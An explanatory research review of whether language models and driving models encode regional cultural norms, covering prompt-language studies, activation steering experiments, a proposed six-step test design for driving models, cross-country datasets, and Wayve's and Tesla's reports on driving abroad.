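If a model learned about Chinese norms mostly from Chinese text, asking it a question in Chinese might be enough to make it express them. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, asked OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in Chinese and English. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, identifies the versions as GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and judged whether personality or circumstances explained someone's behaviour. Their answers put more weight on the group and context in Chinese, and more on the individual and formal logic in English.

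The language of the prompt also affected GPT's advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT had to choose between two insurance slogans. It leaned towards the one about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese and the one about "your future" when prompted in English.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight newer models and found no overall effect of language. They used 30 to 60 questions per test, whereas most of the original tests had 4 to 12. MIT Sloan (2025) reports that the original study collected 100 responses per measure in each language. Repeating the same few questions 100 times shows how consistently a model answers them, but not whether other questions would give the same result.

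The second study, by Sun and Wang, also has problems. They had to write their own questions because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. In one of their four main tests, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction moves English answers towards the Chinese pattern, so the instruction could have hidden an effect of language.

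Sun and Wang also found significant differences in seven of 32 comparisons (eight models on four tests), while chance alone would produce about two. But the affected models changed from test to test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the language used makes a model adopt a whole culture's norms.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgements varied with the language of the prompt. This variation does not necessarily reflect local norms, because on all but one dataset the models agreed with people most often when prompted in English, even when those people had given their judgements in another language.

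In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about daily life in 19 countries and regions. In their opening example, a model describes a Chinese person eating Peking duck when asked in English, but rice and grilled meat when asked in Arabic. Models tended to give more culturally specific detail when prompted in English, so part of the language effect is probably a difference in skill. A model may be able to use more of what it knows about China in English than in Arabic.

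### Economic games and moral dilemmas

Games test choices instead of opinions, although the stakes are imaginary for a language model. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the split, and then neither gets anything.

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) had GPT-3.5 play both games as a member of each of six small-scale societies, using profiles compiled from web searches. The agents for the Machiguenga of Peru and the Tsimané of Bolivia, who cooperate mainly within the family, were more selfish than the agent for the Aché of Paraguay, who share their catch. This difference broadly agrees with what anthropologists have observed.

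The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the profiles described the societies' customs. The web pages behind them could even have reported results from earlier experiments with the same games. The experiment shows that a model can turn a description of a culture into choices that fit it, much as the driving models did better when given the local rule, but not what the model would have done without the description.

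The widest comparison is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, in which eight models answered survey questions on behalf of about 70,000 real people in 74 countries. Each prompt described one person in the local language. The questions measured six preferences, including patience and willingness to take risks. The models' answers agreed modestly with those of the people they imitated, but less well with country averages. For trust, the models' answers rose with people's real answers in only about half of the countries, which is no better than chance.

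The models did worst on the differences between countries, which is where norms show up. A model that encodes how risk-taking varies with age and sex can do fairly well on individuals without encoding how Japan differs from Mexico.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of transport survey participants in cities including Sydney, Dhaka and Hong Kong. Both models were more cautious than the people. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the models' choices were further from the participants' when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English, although Chinese is closer to what the participants speak every day. This again suggests that prompting a model in the local language is a poor way to make it behave like a local.

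*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players decide whether to pay into a shared pot that is multiplied and divided among everyone. Three models each played ten rounds in English and in Vietnamese. Cooperation generally started higher and declined more smoothly in English, while in Vietnamese it often dropped steeply in the early rounds. The figures average only six to ten runs per model. Researchers could link the difference to a Vietnamese norm only if they found the same pattern among Vietnamese people playing the game.

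The Moral Machine Experiment provides a large human baseline for moral dilemmas. It asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapts its results to less deadly dilemmas for robots controlled by language models. The preference for sparing the larger group, scaled from 0 in the country where it is weakest to 1 where it is strongest, is 0.68 in the United States, 0.53 in Mexico, 0.21 in China and 0 in Japan. Japan's score means that its preference was the weakest among 117 countries, not that people there are indifferent to numbers. A robot that always saved the larger group might match the majority's choice in all four countries without reflecting how much the strength of that preference varies between them.

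People who speak different languages also justify their choices differently. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), Arabic and Hindi speakers gave high priority to rights, Spanish speakers to collective well-being and Russian speakers to duty. The models in *One Model, Many Morals* reasoned mostly in terms of consequences in every language except Hindi. Together, the two studies suggest that models vary less than people in the principles they apply, although the comparison is not matched.

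### The objection that wording decides the answer

Most of these tests assume that a model's answer reflects something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked this by putting 180 survey questions to five models and changing only the format. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. The answers of people in different countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that.

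They also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. When the scale included "no preference", the model chose it every time. When they removed that option, it appeared to value some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences depend largely on how the question is asked. The forced choice is still informative about driving, though, because a driver approaching a pedestrian must either stop or carry on.

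A comparison between countries can still hold when the format changes. If reversing the options raises a model's answers by 0.2 whichever country the prompt names, the difference between its answers for Japan and for the United States stays the same. The format test can't rule this out, because its prompts didn't name any countries.

In a separate test, Khan and colleagues had the models answer as people from 15 countries. Even with the better of two prompts, the gap between a model's answers and people's answers was on average almost twice the gap between different countries' answers. Part of the models' gap may come from the method, since a country's average can fall anywhere on the scale while a model has to pick one of four options. But the test gives little reason to think that naming a country makes a model answer like the people who live there.

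Researchers can also vary the prompt format and report whether the result holds. According to MIT Sloan, the differences between Chinese and English held across prompt formats. Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't make cultural tests fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to disprove their own results.

A third reply is to replace opinion questions with situations. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) turned ten questions from the World Values Survey into 600 dilemmas. For example, "How important is God in your life?" became a question about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with ones that employees choose. On the direct questions, a small Llama model refused to answer 10 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent when the prompt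 gave it a detailed national persona. A Qwen model gave the same middling score on 40 per cent of the questions, whatever country it was supposed to represent.

For the dilemmas, Dang and Masud compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two options, so a refusal or neutral reply could not hide a model's preference. All three models they tested were more secular and individualistic in the dilemmas than in their direct answers. The models' stated values therefore didn't match their choices, even though both were only text. But some of the mismatch could come from how the questions were rewritten. For example, a devout employee from a religious minority might well support elective holidays.

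### Looking inside the model

None of these tests shows whether a wrong answer means that the model lacks the local norm or that it fails to apply it. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal activity, which at each layer is a long list of numbers $h$ for every word or word fragment. A linear probe turns that list into a probability, for example that the text is about Turkey:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

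Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. If it predicts their labels well, the layer contains the information in a simple form. The model may still not use that information, as the erasure experiments described earlier showed. A probe could also identify Turkish prompts from their language alone, without detecting anything about Turkish customs.

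A stronger test is to change $h$ and observe the output. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, after measuring how much cultural knowledge models have but don't apply. For example, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

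Researchers tested seven language models on questions with an American answer and a local one, such as which of two names is more common "here". They asked the questions in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and in the local language, such as Turkish, without naming a country. The difference in accuracy, which they call the explicit-implicit localization gap, was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps than smaller models from the same family.

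Weaker skills in Turkish or Bengali could explain only part of the gap, because there was also a gap for American questions, where both prompts were in English. On these, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, rose from 60 to 90 per cent when the prompt mentioned the United States. The model evidently had the information but did not use it until the prompt indicated the country.

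Veselovsky and colleagues found that putting a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of the gap. The dish has nothing to do with which names are common, so it works much like the colour of a road sign in a driving video. A model that switches this easily could also switch when it shouldn't, for instance when someone in Chicago mentions a Turkish dish.

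The researchers then looked for the layers where the switch happens in Gemma 2 9B. Suppose an English prompt offers the names (1) George and (2) Sergey, and the model picks 1. A Russian version offers the same names as A and B, and the model picks B. The researchers copied the model's activity at the end of the Russian prompt into the same layer of the English run. Copying at an early layer had little effect, and copying at a late layer made the model output B. Copying at a layer in between made it much more likely to answer 2, which is the Russian choice in the English numbering, so the copied activity must have carried a preference for the local answer and not just the letter B.

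This effect appeared around layer 23 and faded around layer 30. The layers were the same when a sentence naming the country supplied the context, which suggests that both kinds of hint act through the same part of the model. The language alone had a weaker effect.

Finally, they tried to produce the switch without any hint. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that named the country ($D^+$) and over the same prompts without the country ($D^-$), and took the difference as a direction $v$:

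$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activity as it answered, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table shows how often the model gave the local answer when the direction came from prompts in the local languages. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of the gap that steering closed.

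| Questions about | No hint except the language | Steered | Country named | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% | 43% |
| Culture, written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 56% | 61% | 79% | 21% |
| Culture, from the benchmark CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% | 16% |

Steering worked best for cities and names, which are facts about a place rather than norms. It was much less effective on the broader questions about culture, although a direction taken from English prompts closed about 30 per cent of the gap on both sets of those questions. The experiment shows that the model encodes information about countries, in the sense used here that the information is in a form that changes its answers, but the evidence is weaker for customs than for names.

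A direction built by averaging those of other countries also helped, raising the rate of local answers to Russian questions from 55 to 69 per cent. One option was always American, but the researchers found a similar improvement when the options came from several countries, which suggests that the direction does more than steer the model away from American answers. Part of the effect may therefore come from a general mechanism that makes the model use whatever local context it has, rather than from separate knowledge of each culture.

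Dang and Masud tried to steer values more precisely in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used the two axes on which the World Values Survey places countries, one from traditional to secular and one from a concern with survival to self-expression. They tested each layer and steered at the four with the largest effect. When they steered a model along one axis, it also moved 70 to 90 per cent as far along the other.

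They see this as a sign that the models have absorbed a real pattern, since the two axes are also correlated across countries. But the dilemmas could produce the same result if the secular option and the self-expressive option were each usually the more permissive choice. In either case, this method could not change one value without changing the other.

### From text to movement

A language model can learn a rule from text even if few people follow it. A model trained on India's traffic handbook can reproduce the rule that drivers must give way at crossings without signals, but it needs other evidence to predict that many drivers don't. Combining the language model with a model trained on recordings of behaviour could help identify behaviour that is common but disapproved of.

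Stating a norm is also different from acting on it. In Dang and Masud's tests, the models' choices differed from their stated values even though both tasks used only words. A driving system has to turn what it knows into braking within a second or two, so being able to explain that drivers in a city usually let pedestrians go first is weak evidence that it will do so itself.

The explicit-implicit gap complicates transfer tests, because a driving model that gets local habits wrong in a new city may have learned them but failed to identify the city. If the model has an input for location, specifying the city without giving its rule would help to check this, as with the driving questions.

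Steering should also work on models of movement, because they have the same kind of internal activity. Researchers have already used a similar method to reverse a rolling ball in generated video. Steering along a direction that represents a local habit should change how often drivers stop but not how far their cars travel while braking, which gives a control that text lacks. Dang and Masud's results are a reason to check this, since a direction meant to change courtesy might also change speed or traffic density.

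## A test design that separates norms from physics and from local cues

Each test described so far leaves at least one other explanation open. A model can lose accuracy abroad because the roads are unfamiliar, and refitting a few weights can correct for differences in congestion as easily as differences in courtesy. Running several tests on the same model can rule out more of these explanations, because a model that relies on road signs would fail different tests from one that applies its home region's norms. The six-step experiment below combines methods that researchers have so far used separately, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole. The example throughout is a model that predicts whether an approaching car will stop for a pedestrian.

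### Step 1: sort moments into forced motion and free choice

Most recorded driving contains no decision about who goes first. In *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting*, Zheng, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues (2025) note that drivers often go straight on unless something forces them to decide. They give the example of a traffic light that turns yellow as a car approaches, when the driver can either brake or speed up to get through. Averages over a whole dataset can hide such moments. When Zheng and colleagues sorted drivers in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 by style, the mix looked similar in both datasets.

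The researchers therefore begin by finding encounters. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, use a simple rule for two road users whose paths cross. They divide each one's distance $d$ from the crossing point by its speed $v$, and count an interaction if the two arrival times come within three seconds of each other:

$$\left|\frac{d_1}{v_1}-\frac{d_2}{v_2}\right| \le 3 \text{ s}$$

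A car 40 metres away at 10 m/s will arrive in 4 seconds, and a pedestrian 3 metres away at 1.2 m/s will arrive in 2.5, so this pair counts. The rule would miss a pedestrian standing at the kerb, because at zero speed the arrival time is infinite. For vehicles that have to stop, Zhan and colleagues count any wait longer than three seconds, and a similar rule would work for pedestrians.

Next, the researchers sort the encounters by whether the driver has room to stop. At 10 m/s with brakes that slow the car at 4 m/s², a driver who reacts in 0.67 seconds needs 19.2 metres to stop, and one who takes 1.5 seconds needs 27.5. If the pedestrian steps out less than 19.2 metres ahead, the driver cannot stop in time and the motion is forced. Beyond 27.5 metres the driver can choose whether to stop, and the researchers set aside the cases in between. On the icy road from the earlier example, these distances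 rise to 40 and 48.3 metres, so the researchers must either measure the road's grip or use only encounters from dry days.

Researchers should not sort encounters by how uniformly people behaved, because that would misclassify a widely followed norm, such as waiting at red lights in Nagoya, as physically forced motion.

The forced set also needs both cars that carry on and cars that stop. If it contained only cars that were too close to stop, a model that always predicted "carry on" would score 100 per cent. The researchers can balance the set by adding cars that have to stop because a stationary queue blocks the road.

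Software can do some of this work. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video*, automatically labelled stopping, starting and other changes of speed, and all 272 labels that reviewers checked were correct. These labels show that a car stopped, but not whether it could have carried on. *CASCADE*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, may help with this because it links drivers' actions to their causes, such as other road users and traffic signals, in more than 2,000 clips. Sideways movements are harder to label. Bao and colleagues left them out because only 50 to 60 per cent of the labels from a partly automatic method were right in a spot check on NVIDIA recordings.

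### Step 2: test in a second home city and a city abroad

The researchers train the model in one city and test it on new recordings from that city, from another city in the same country and from a city abroad. The second domestic city shows how much accuracy the model loses when the city changes but the country doesn't. That loss can be large, as when the Las Vegas planner dropped 34 points in Pittsburgh. Suppose the results are as follows.

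| Moments | Training city | Second home city | City abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced motion | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Free choice | 88% | 84% | 63% |

The country effect is the accuracy in the second home city minus the accuracy abroad. It is 1 point for forced motion and 21 points for free choice, a difference of 20:

$$(84-63)-(95-94)=20$$

If the researchers had compared against the training city instead, the difference would have been 24 points, including the 4 points that the model loses within the country it was trained in.

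Subtracting the effect on forced motion removes problems that affect both kinds of moment equally, but some problems mainly affect free choice. A car's speed and distance are enough to show that it can't stop in time. To predict whether a driver will choose to stop, the model may also have to recognise the markings of a crossing or see which way a pedestrian is facing. If crossings look different abroad, the model could lose 21 points on free choice and only one on forced motion, even if drivers in both countries follow the same norm. Faster or denser traffic abroad could have the same effect. The 20-point difference therefore doesn't count as cultural until the matching and swap steps have dealt with these possibilities.

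Drivers abroad may also be harder to predict, so the researchers compare the visiting model with one trained in the city abroad. If this local model gets 85 per cent of the free choices right, the visiting model lacks something that can be learned from local data. If the local model gets only 65 per cent right, most of the drop comes from the drivers being harder to predict.

The direction of the errors matters too. With 400 free choices in the city abroad, an accuracy of 63 per cent means 148 errors. Suppose most drivers at home give way. If the model predicted in 130 of those errors that a car would stop and it carried on, the model is probably applying its home norm. If the errors are split evenly between cars wrongly predicted to stop and cars wrongly predicted to carry on, the model may be having trouble reading the scene.

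### Step 3: match the scenes

The countries should drive on the same side of the road, as the United States and Germany do, or Britain and Australia. If a model receives only positions and speeds, researchers can also mirror recordings from a country that drives on the left, which changes the side without changing who gives way. Mirrored video would be less useful because the writing on signs would be reversed.

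Within each pair of countries, the researchers match encounters on approach speed, traffic density, number of lanes and type of crossing, and drop those without a match. If different teams recorded the datasets for different purposes, there may be no matching encounters. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses recordings of a roundabout in Germany, highways in China and city streets in Boston and Singapore, and describes them as covering contrasting driving cultures. Any difference between its German and Chinese drivers could come from comparing a roundabout with highways.

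Drivers who intend to give way often slow down early. Matching cars on their speed 20 metres from the crossing would therefore pair drivers who had already made the same decision, which would hide part of the norm. The researchers should measure speed earlier, before the driver could have seen the pedestrian.

The two countries should also have the same law on giving way. If drivers must give way in only one of them, the test may detect a codified rule rather than a cultural norm. Differences in policing are harder to match and could still explain part of the result.

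Suppose that in matched scenes, accuracy on free choice is still 84 per cent in the second home city but rises from 63 to 69 per cent abroad, while forced-motion results stay the same. The country effect on free choice is then 15 points instead of 21, and the other 6 points came from differences in roads or traffic.

### Step 4: swap appearance and behaviour

Even matched streets differ in their signs, paving and vehicles. In simulation, researchers can change a street's appearance while keeping everyone's movements the same, or change the movements while keeping the appearance the same.

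For the first swap, the researchers give scenes from the second home city the look of the city abroad. A world model such as GAIA-2 could do this if they fixed the position of every road user throughout. AlpaSim might also work. It is an open-source simulator that combines real sensor data with virtual driving, according to NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026).

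Generated video may contain flaws that lower accuracy, so the researchers also need a generated version of each scene that keeps its home appearance. If accuracy on free choice were 84 per cent on the original recordings, 82 per cent on the generated home version and 79 per cent on the version with the foreign appearance, then appearance would account for 3 points of the 5-point drop.

For the second swap, the researchers keep the home appearance but use movements recorded abroad in a matched scene. If accuracy falls from 82 to 70 per cent, behaviour accounts for 12 points. In this example, the two losses add up to the 15 points that remained after matching. Real losses may not add up exactly, because an unfamiliar street could also make unfamiliar behaviour harder to interpret.

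The model's predictions are more informative than its error count. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers give way at home and 30 per cent abroad. If changing only the signs to foreign ones moves the model's prediction from 80 towards 30 per cent, the model is using the signs as a local cue. If the change leads to more errors in both directions, the model may just be recognising the scene less accurately.

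A model that has learned several norms could also use signs to choose between them. The first swap tests this by putting foreign signs on a street where drivers still follow the home norm. If the model also uses drivers' behaviour, it should return to the home norm after a few drivers give way.

### Step 5: recalibrate one small component

The researchers now adjust a small part of the model with data from abroad and see which errors disappear. This is easiest if the model already has a separate component for local habits, as in Liu and colleagues' design. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues' method similarly moves parts of a model to a new setting without retraining them.

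A small adjustment can correct many kinds of difference, so the researchers should try adjusting more than one component. They could first refit only the part that processes images, using unlabelled photographs of streets abroad. Still photographs show very little about who gives way, so if the errors on free choice disappear, they came mostly from how the streets look.

The researchers then restore the original image component and use a few hundred encounters from abroad to refit only the part that sets the probability of stopping. If accuracy on free choice rises to the local model's level and accuracy on forced motion stays at 94 per cent, the original model had the wrong expectation about people's choices. They repeat this refit in the second home city to measure how much a model gains simply from adjusting to a new town.

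Like the fitted weights discussed earlier, this step shows how people choose but not why.

### Step 6: show the model local behaviour

In the last step, the researchers show the model a short clip of local drivers before asking for a prediction, without changing its parameters. As in the earlier example, ten drivers can be enough to tell the two regions apart. If only three of them give way, a model that has learned both norms and can use the clip should predict that close to 30 per cent of local drivers give way. The clip must fit within the model's memory, which could be a problem for video models that process only a few seconds at a time.

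*Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) introduces *TrajICL*, a pedestrian model that adapts in this way. It selects the example paths from a new place that are most relevant to the current situation and uses them to predict where a person will walk. Its training data were entirely synthetic. The same approach could be tried on drivers at crossings.

Two control clips help interpret a change in the predictions. One shows the same street with no traffic, so it includes the signs and paving but no driver behaviour. The other shows cars stopping because a queue blocks the road. Those stops are not evidence of courtesy, so if the model predicts that more drivers will give way when given this clip, it is copying recent movements rather than applying a norm.

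### What each hypothesis predicts

A model trained in a single city has little chance to learn several norms. To test for switching between norms, the researchers would repeat the steps with a model trained on several countries other than the test country. The table assumes that drivers in the two countries do behave differently, and that the free-choice set contains equal numbers of drivers who stop and drivers who carry on, so that guessing scores 50 per cent.

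| Test | Only physics | One region's norms | Several norms with switching | Local cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free choice in the training city | About 50% correct | High accuracy | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| 2. Free choice elsewhere | Still about 50% | Large drop abroad, small drop at home | Small drop | Drop wherever streets look different, even at home |
| 3. Matched scenes abroad | Still about 50% | Drop remains | Small drop | Drop remains |
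| 4a. Foreign appearance, home behaviour | No change | No change | Any change fades as drivers are seen | Predictions change |
| 4b. Home appearance, foreign behaviour | No change | Predictions keep to the home norm, so errors rise | Predictions move to the foreign norm | Predictions follow the home signs, so errors rise |
| 5. Refitting the choice component | Large gain in every city | Large gain abroad, small gain at home | Small gain | Gain disappears if the signs change |
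| 6. Clip of local drivers | No change | No change | Predictions move to the local rate | Change only if the clip shows new signs |

In the invented example, 88 per cent accuracy on free choice in the training city rules out a model that has learned only physics. The 15-point drop in matched scenes makes it unlikely that the model switches successfully between regional norms. It could still be applying one region's norms or relying on local cues. In the swaps, behaviour mattered four times as much as appearance, which suggests that the model mostly applies its home region's norm and relies slightly on local cues.

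### How many regions the test needs

A test in one city abroad can show how a particular model behaves there. To show that national norms generally cause models to fail abroad, researchers need to test many countries. Drivers in one country share laws, roads and habits, so even millions of clips from three countries provide a sample of only three for comparing countries.

Suppose the researchers test the model in $K$ foreign countries, with $n$ free choices in each, and average the country effects. The standard error of that average, ignoring any error in the home figure, is

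$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between countries, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for a single prediction, which is about 48 points when 63 per cent of predictions are right. If $\tau$ is 10 points, the standard error is 5.84 points with three countries and 1,000 encounters in each. A million encounters in each country would lower it only to 5.77, while 25 countries with 1,000 encounters each would lower it to 2.02. With three countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 25 points on either side of the average, so even an average effect of 21 points could be due to chance.

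Training one model in each of 25 countries and testing it in the other 24 would produce 600 results, but they would not be independent, because they would come from only 25 countries. Clips from a single drive are not independent either, because they share a driver, a road and the weather. Bao and colleagues therefore resample whole recordings instead of single clips when they estimate uncertainty, and a comparison of countries should resample whole countries for the same reason.

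Social scientists face the same problem with international surveys, which often include thousands of people from only a few countries. In *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, Bryan and Jenkins used simulated data to estimate how many countries such studies need. They suggest at least 25 for continuous outcomes and at least 30 for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a driver stops. With only five countries, their yes-or-no model underestimated the variation between countries by more than 30 per cent. They warn that no single minimum suits every study and that more complicated models need more countries.

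Better statistical methods reduce the errors but can't fully make up for having too few countries. Damian, Meuleman and van Oorschot, in *Estimation of country-level effects in cross-national survey research using multilevel modelling*, cite work by Elff and colleagues in which a refined method gave accurate estimates with as few as five countries. But in their own simulations, studies often missed real country-level influences. With a standard method and 1,000 people per country, studies detected a large influence 60 per cent of the time with 15 countries and 86 per cent with 30. They detected a medium influence only 38 per cent of the time, even with 40 countries. A study testing for a link between drivers' courtesy and policing, for instance, could easily miss a real one.

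### Datasets that could support the test

The best-known driving datasets come mainly from a handful of American and European cities and Singapore, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). The table lists some that cover more than one country.

| Dataset | Countries or territories | Hours | Main gap for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
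| INTERACTION | 3 in its list of sites | 16.5 | One matched roundabout per country |
| NVIDIA's driving dataset | 25 | 1,727 | No city labels |
| EgoManeuver | 26 | 191 | 91% of the hours are American |
| *PAVE* (2025) | 2 | Over 140 | Only about 40 hours of human driving |
| CROWD | 238 | 36,204 | Unverified automatic labels |

The INTERACTION dataset comes closest to the matching in step 3. Zhan and colleagues used drones to film roundabouts in the United States, Germany and China where entering drivers must give way to those already inside. Traffic keeps to the right in all three countries. But the Chinese roundabout had only about 9 vehicles a minute, compared with 20 at the German one and 24 at the American one. Drivers there might wait less simply because they meet fewer cars.

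The dataset also has no second matched roundabout in any of the three countries, because the other two American roundabouts rely mostly or entirely on stop signs. Its German and Chinese merges both require drivers to take turns, but one is on a city street and the other at a motorway entrance. Zhan and colleagues chose busy places and times to record as many interactions as possible, so the drivers may not be typical of their countries. They name Bulgaria as a fourth country but list no sites there.

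NVIDIA's dataset covers 25 countries, which meets Bryan and Jenkins's lower threshold but not the higher one. They are the United States and 24 members of the European Union, and all of them drive on the right. Half of the 310,895 clips are American, while Bulgaria has 954, or about 5.3 hours. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, which is long enough for many encounters at a crossing. The metadata give the country, month and hour but not the city, so researchers can't use them to pick a second home city for step 2.

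The recordings come from planned data-collection trips, and the drivers may have been more careful than usual, so it would be safer to study the other vehicles in view. In *Machine Labels Inquiry*, a dataset user, dg0987, reported finding three-dimensional boxes around objects but no labels for road elements, so researchers may have to locate the crossings themselves. The licence on the dataset's page is another obstacle because it treats benchmark results as confidential.

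EgoManeuver, Bao and colleagues' collection, combines seven datasets, including part of NVIDIA's. Only about 0.8 hours show driving on the left, all from Singapore. Every merge comes from one dataset recorded in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the collection can't show how merging differs between countries. *PAVE* covers China and the United States, but more than 100 hours of it show cars driving themselves. Those cars' behavior reflects the manufacturers' software, so only the other drivers on the road could provide evidence of a norm in those hours.

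*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) describes the dashcam collection with the widest coverage. It now has 107,407 segments, up from the 51,753 mentioned earlier, with a median length of 14.5 minutes. The coverage is very uneven, with 29 per cent of the hours from the United States and 3 per cent from Africa, and more than half of the places have only one segment. The collection also excludes footage dominated by near misses and confrontations, and this exclusion could make drivers look more courteous than they are. The videos remain on YouTube, so some may disappear.

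Even so, CROWD could support a first trial of the design. It has 2,280 hours of video from New York, 1,714 from Chicago and 543 from Seoul, all cities where people drive on the right. Researchers could train a model on New York, use Chicago as the second home city and Seoul as the city abroad, and keep all of each uploader's videos in either the training set or the test set. They would have to estimate speeds and distances from the video and check a sample by hand, since an error of a few metres could make a forced motion look like a free choice.

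## What companies report when their systems drive in new countries

Several companies run learned driving systems outside their home countries, and they record far more driving than academic researchers can. But the companies usually choose the routes and the measure of success, and on most drives a person sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Their reports can show that a system works abroad, but they rarely show why it works.

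### How much local data Wayve needed

The British company Wayve, which began driving in the United States in October 2024, has published the most figures. According to *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025), Wayve said that 500 hours of American data, gathered over eight weeks, brought its model close to its British performance. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that the model did worse before it had any American data, then improved fivefold after 100 hours and fortyfold after another 400.

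Neither article says what was measured. If it was the distance between interventions by the safety driver, a fortyfold gain could mean going from 1 kilometre to 40 or from 100 to 4,000. Some press coverage was even less precise. UKTN's *Wayve’s AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* changed "approaching" British performance to "equivalently successful".

Much of the early gain may have had little to do with culture. Britain drives on the left and America on the right, so the model first had to learn to drive on the other side of the road. The other American skills that Wayve lists include reading road signs, turning right on red and merging from short slip roads, which depend mostly on law and road design. Norms could matter more at four-way stops, because drivers who arrive at about the same time have to work out who goes first.

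Wayve then tested the model in Germany and reported that, without fine-tuning, it did three times as well as in the first American tests. The company credits the variety of its training data. A simpler explanation is that the model had already learned from American recordings to drive on the right. The German routes may also have been easier.

Wayve also says that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in every region more than local data alone did. As with the NAVSIM planner in Singapore, the extra data may simply have improved the model's driving in general.

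UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* reports that the system completed its first drives there on the first day and had doubled its score on an "internal metric" a month later. EVMagz reports that Japanese recordings made up 1 per cent of the data at that point and 2 per cent after three months. Without the total, we can't tell from these shares how much driving the model needed. One per cent could be 100 hours or 10,000, depending on whether the total was 10,000 hours or a million.

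Wayve reported performance gains of up to 275 per cent in Japan, 210 per cent in the United States, 190 per cent in Germany and 150 per cent in Britain. Japanese norms can't explain the gain in Britain, so much of the improvement was probably general. A gain of 275 per cent multiplies performance by 3.75, and a gain of 150 per cent multiplies it by 2.5. If Wayve used the same measure and starting point everywhere, only the ratio of the two, a factor of 1.5, was specific to Japan. That factor includes Japanese signs and streets as well as driving habits.

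### New cities in familiar countries

In 2025 Wayve used one model to drive in cities in Europe, North America and Japan without retraining it between cities. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities. The company had no earlier data from 14 per cent of them (about 13) and only sparse data from partners for another 47 per cent. It had never driven its system in 62 per cent of the 90 cities.

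However, a city can be new to a model without being in a new country. Wayve's own fleets had collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. In a set of Wayve slides, Fabris gives Minato as an example of a city with no data, but Minato is a ward in central Tokyo. Although its streets were new to the model, its drivers presumably behave much like those in the rest of Tokyo.

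By February 2026 the tour had covered more than 500 cities. Wayve (2026) states that it had no local data for 219 of them, less than 10 kilometres of driving for 260, and less than 100 kilometres for another 81. Ten kilometres is about 20 minutes of driving at 30 km/h, so those 260 cities were almost new to the model as well.

Wayve calls all these drives zero-shot because it didn't fine-tune for individual cities, but only the drives in the 219 cities without local data meet the stricter definition used earlier. Even those drives don't show transfer to a new country, because the training data came from more than 70 countries and Wayve doesn't say whether the tour visited any country outside that group.

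### Tesla in Europe and China

Regulators have examined Tesla's system more closely. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while a person watches the road. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the agency and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents".

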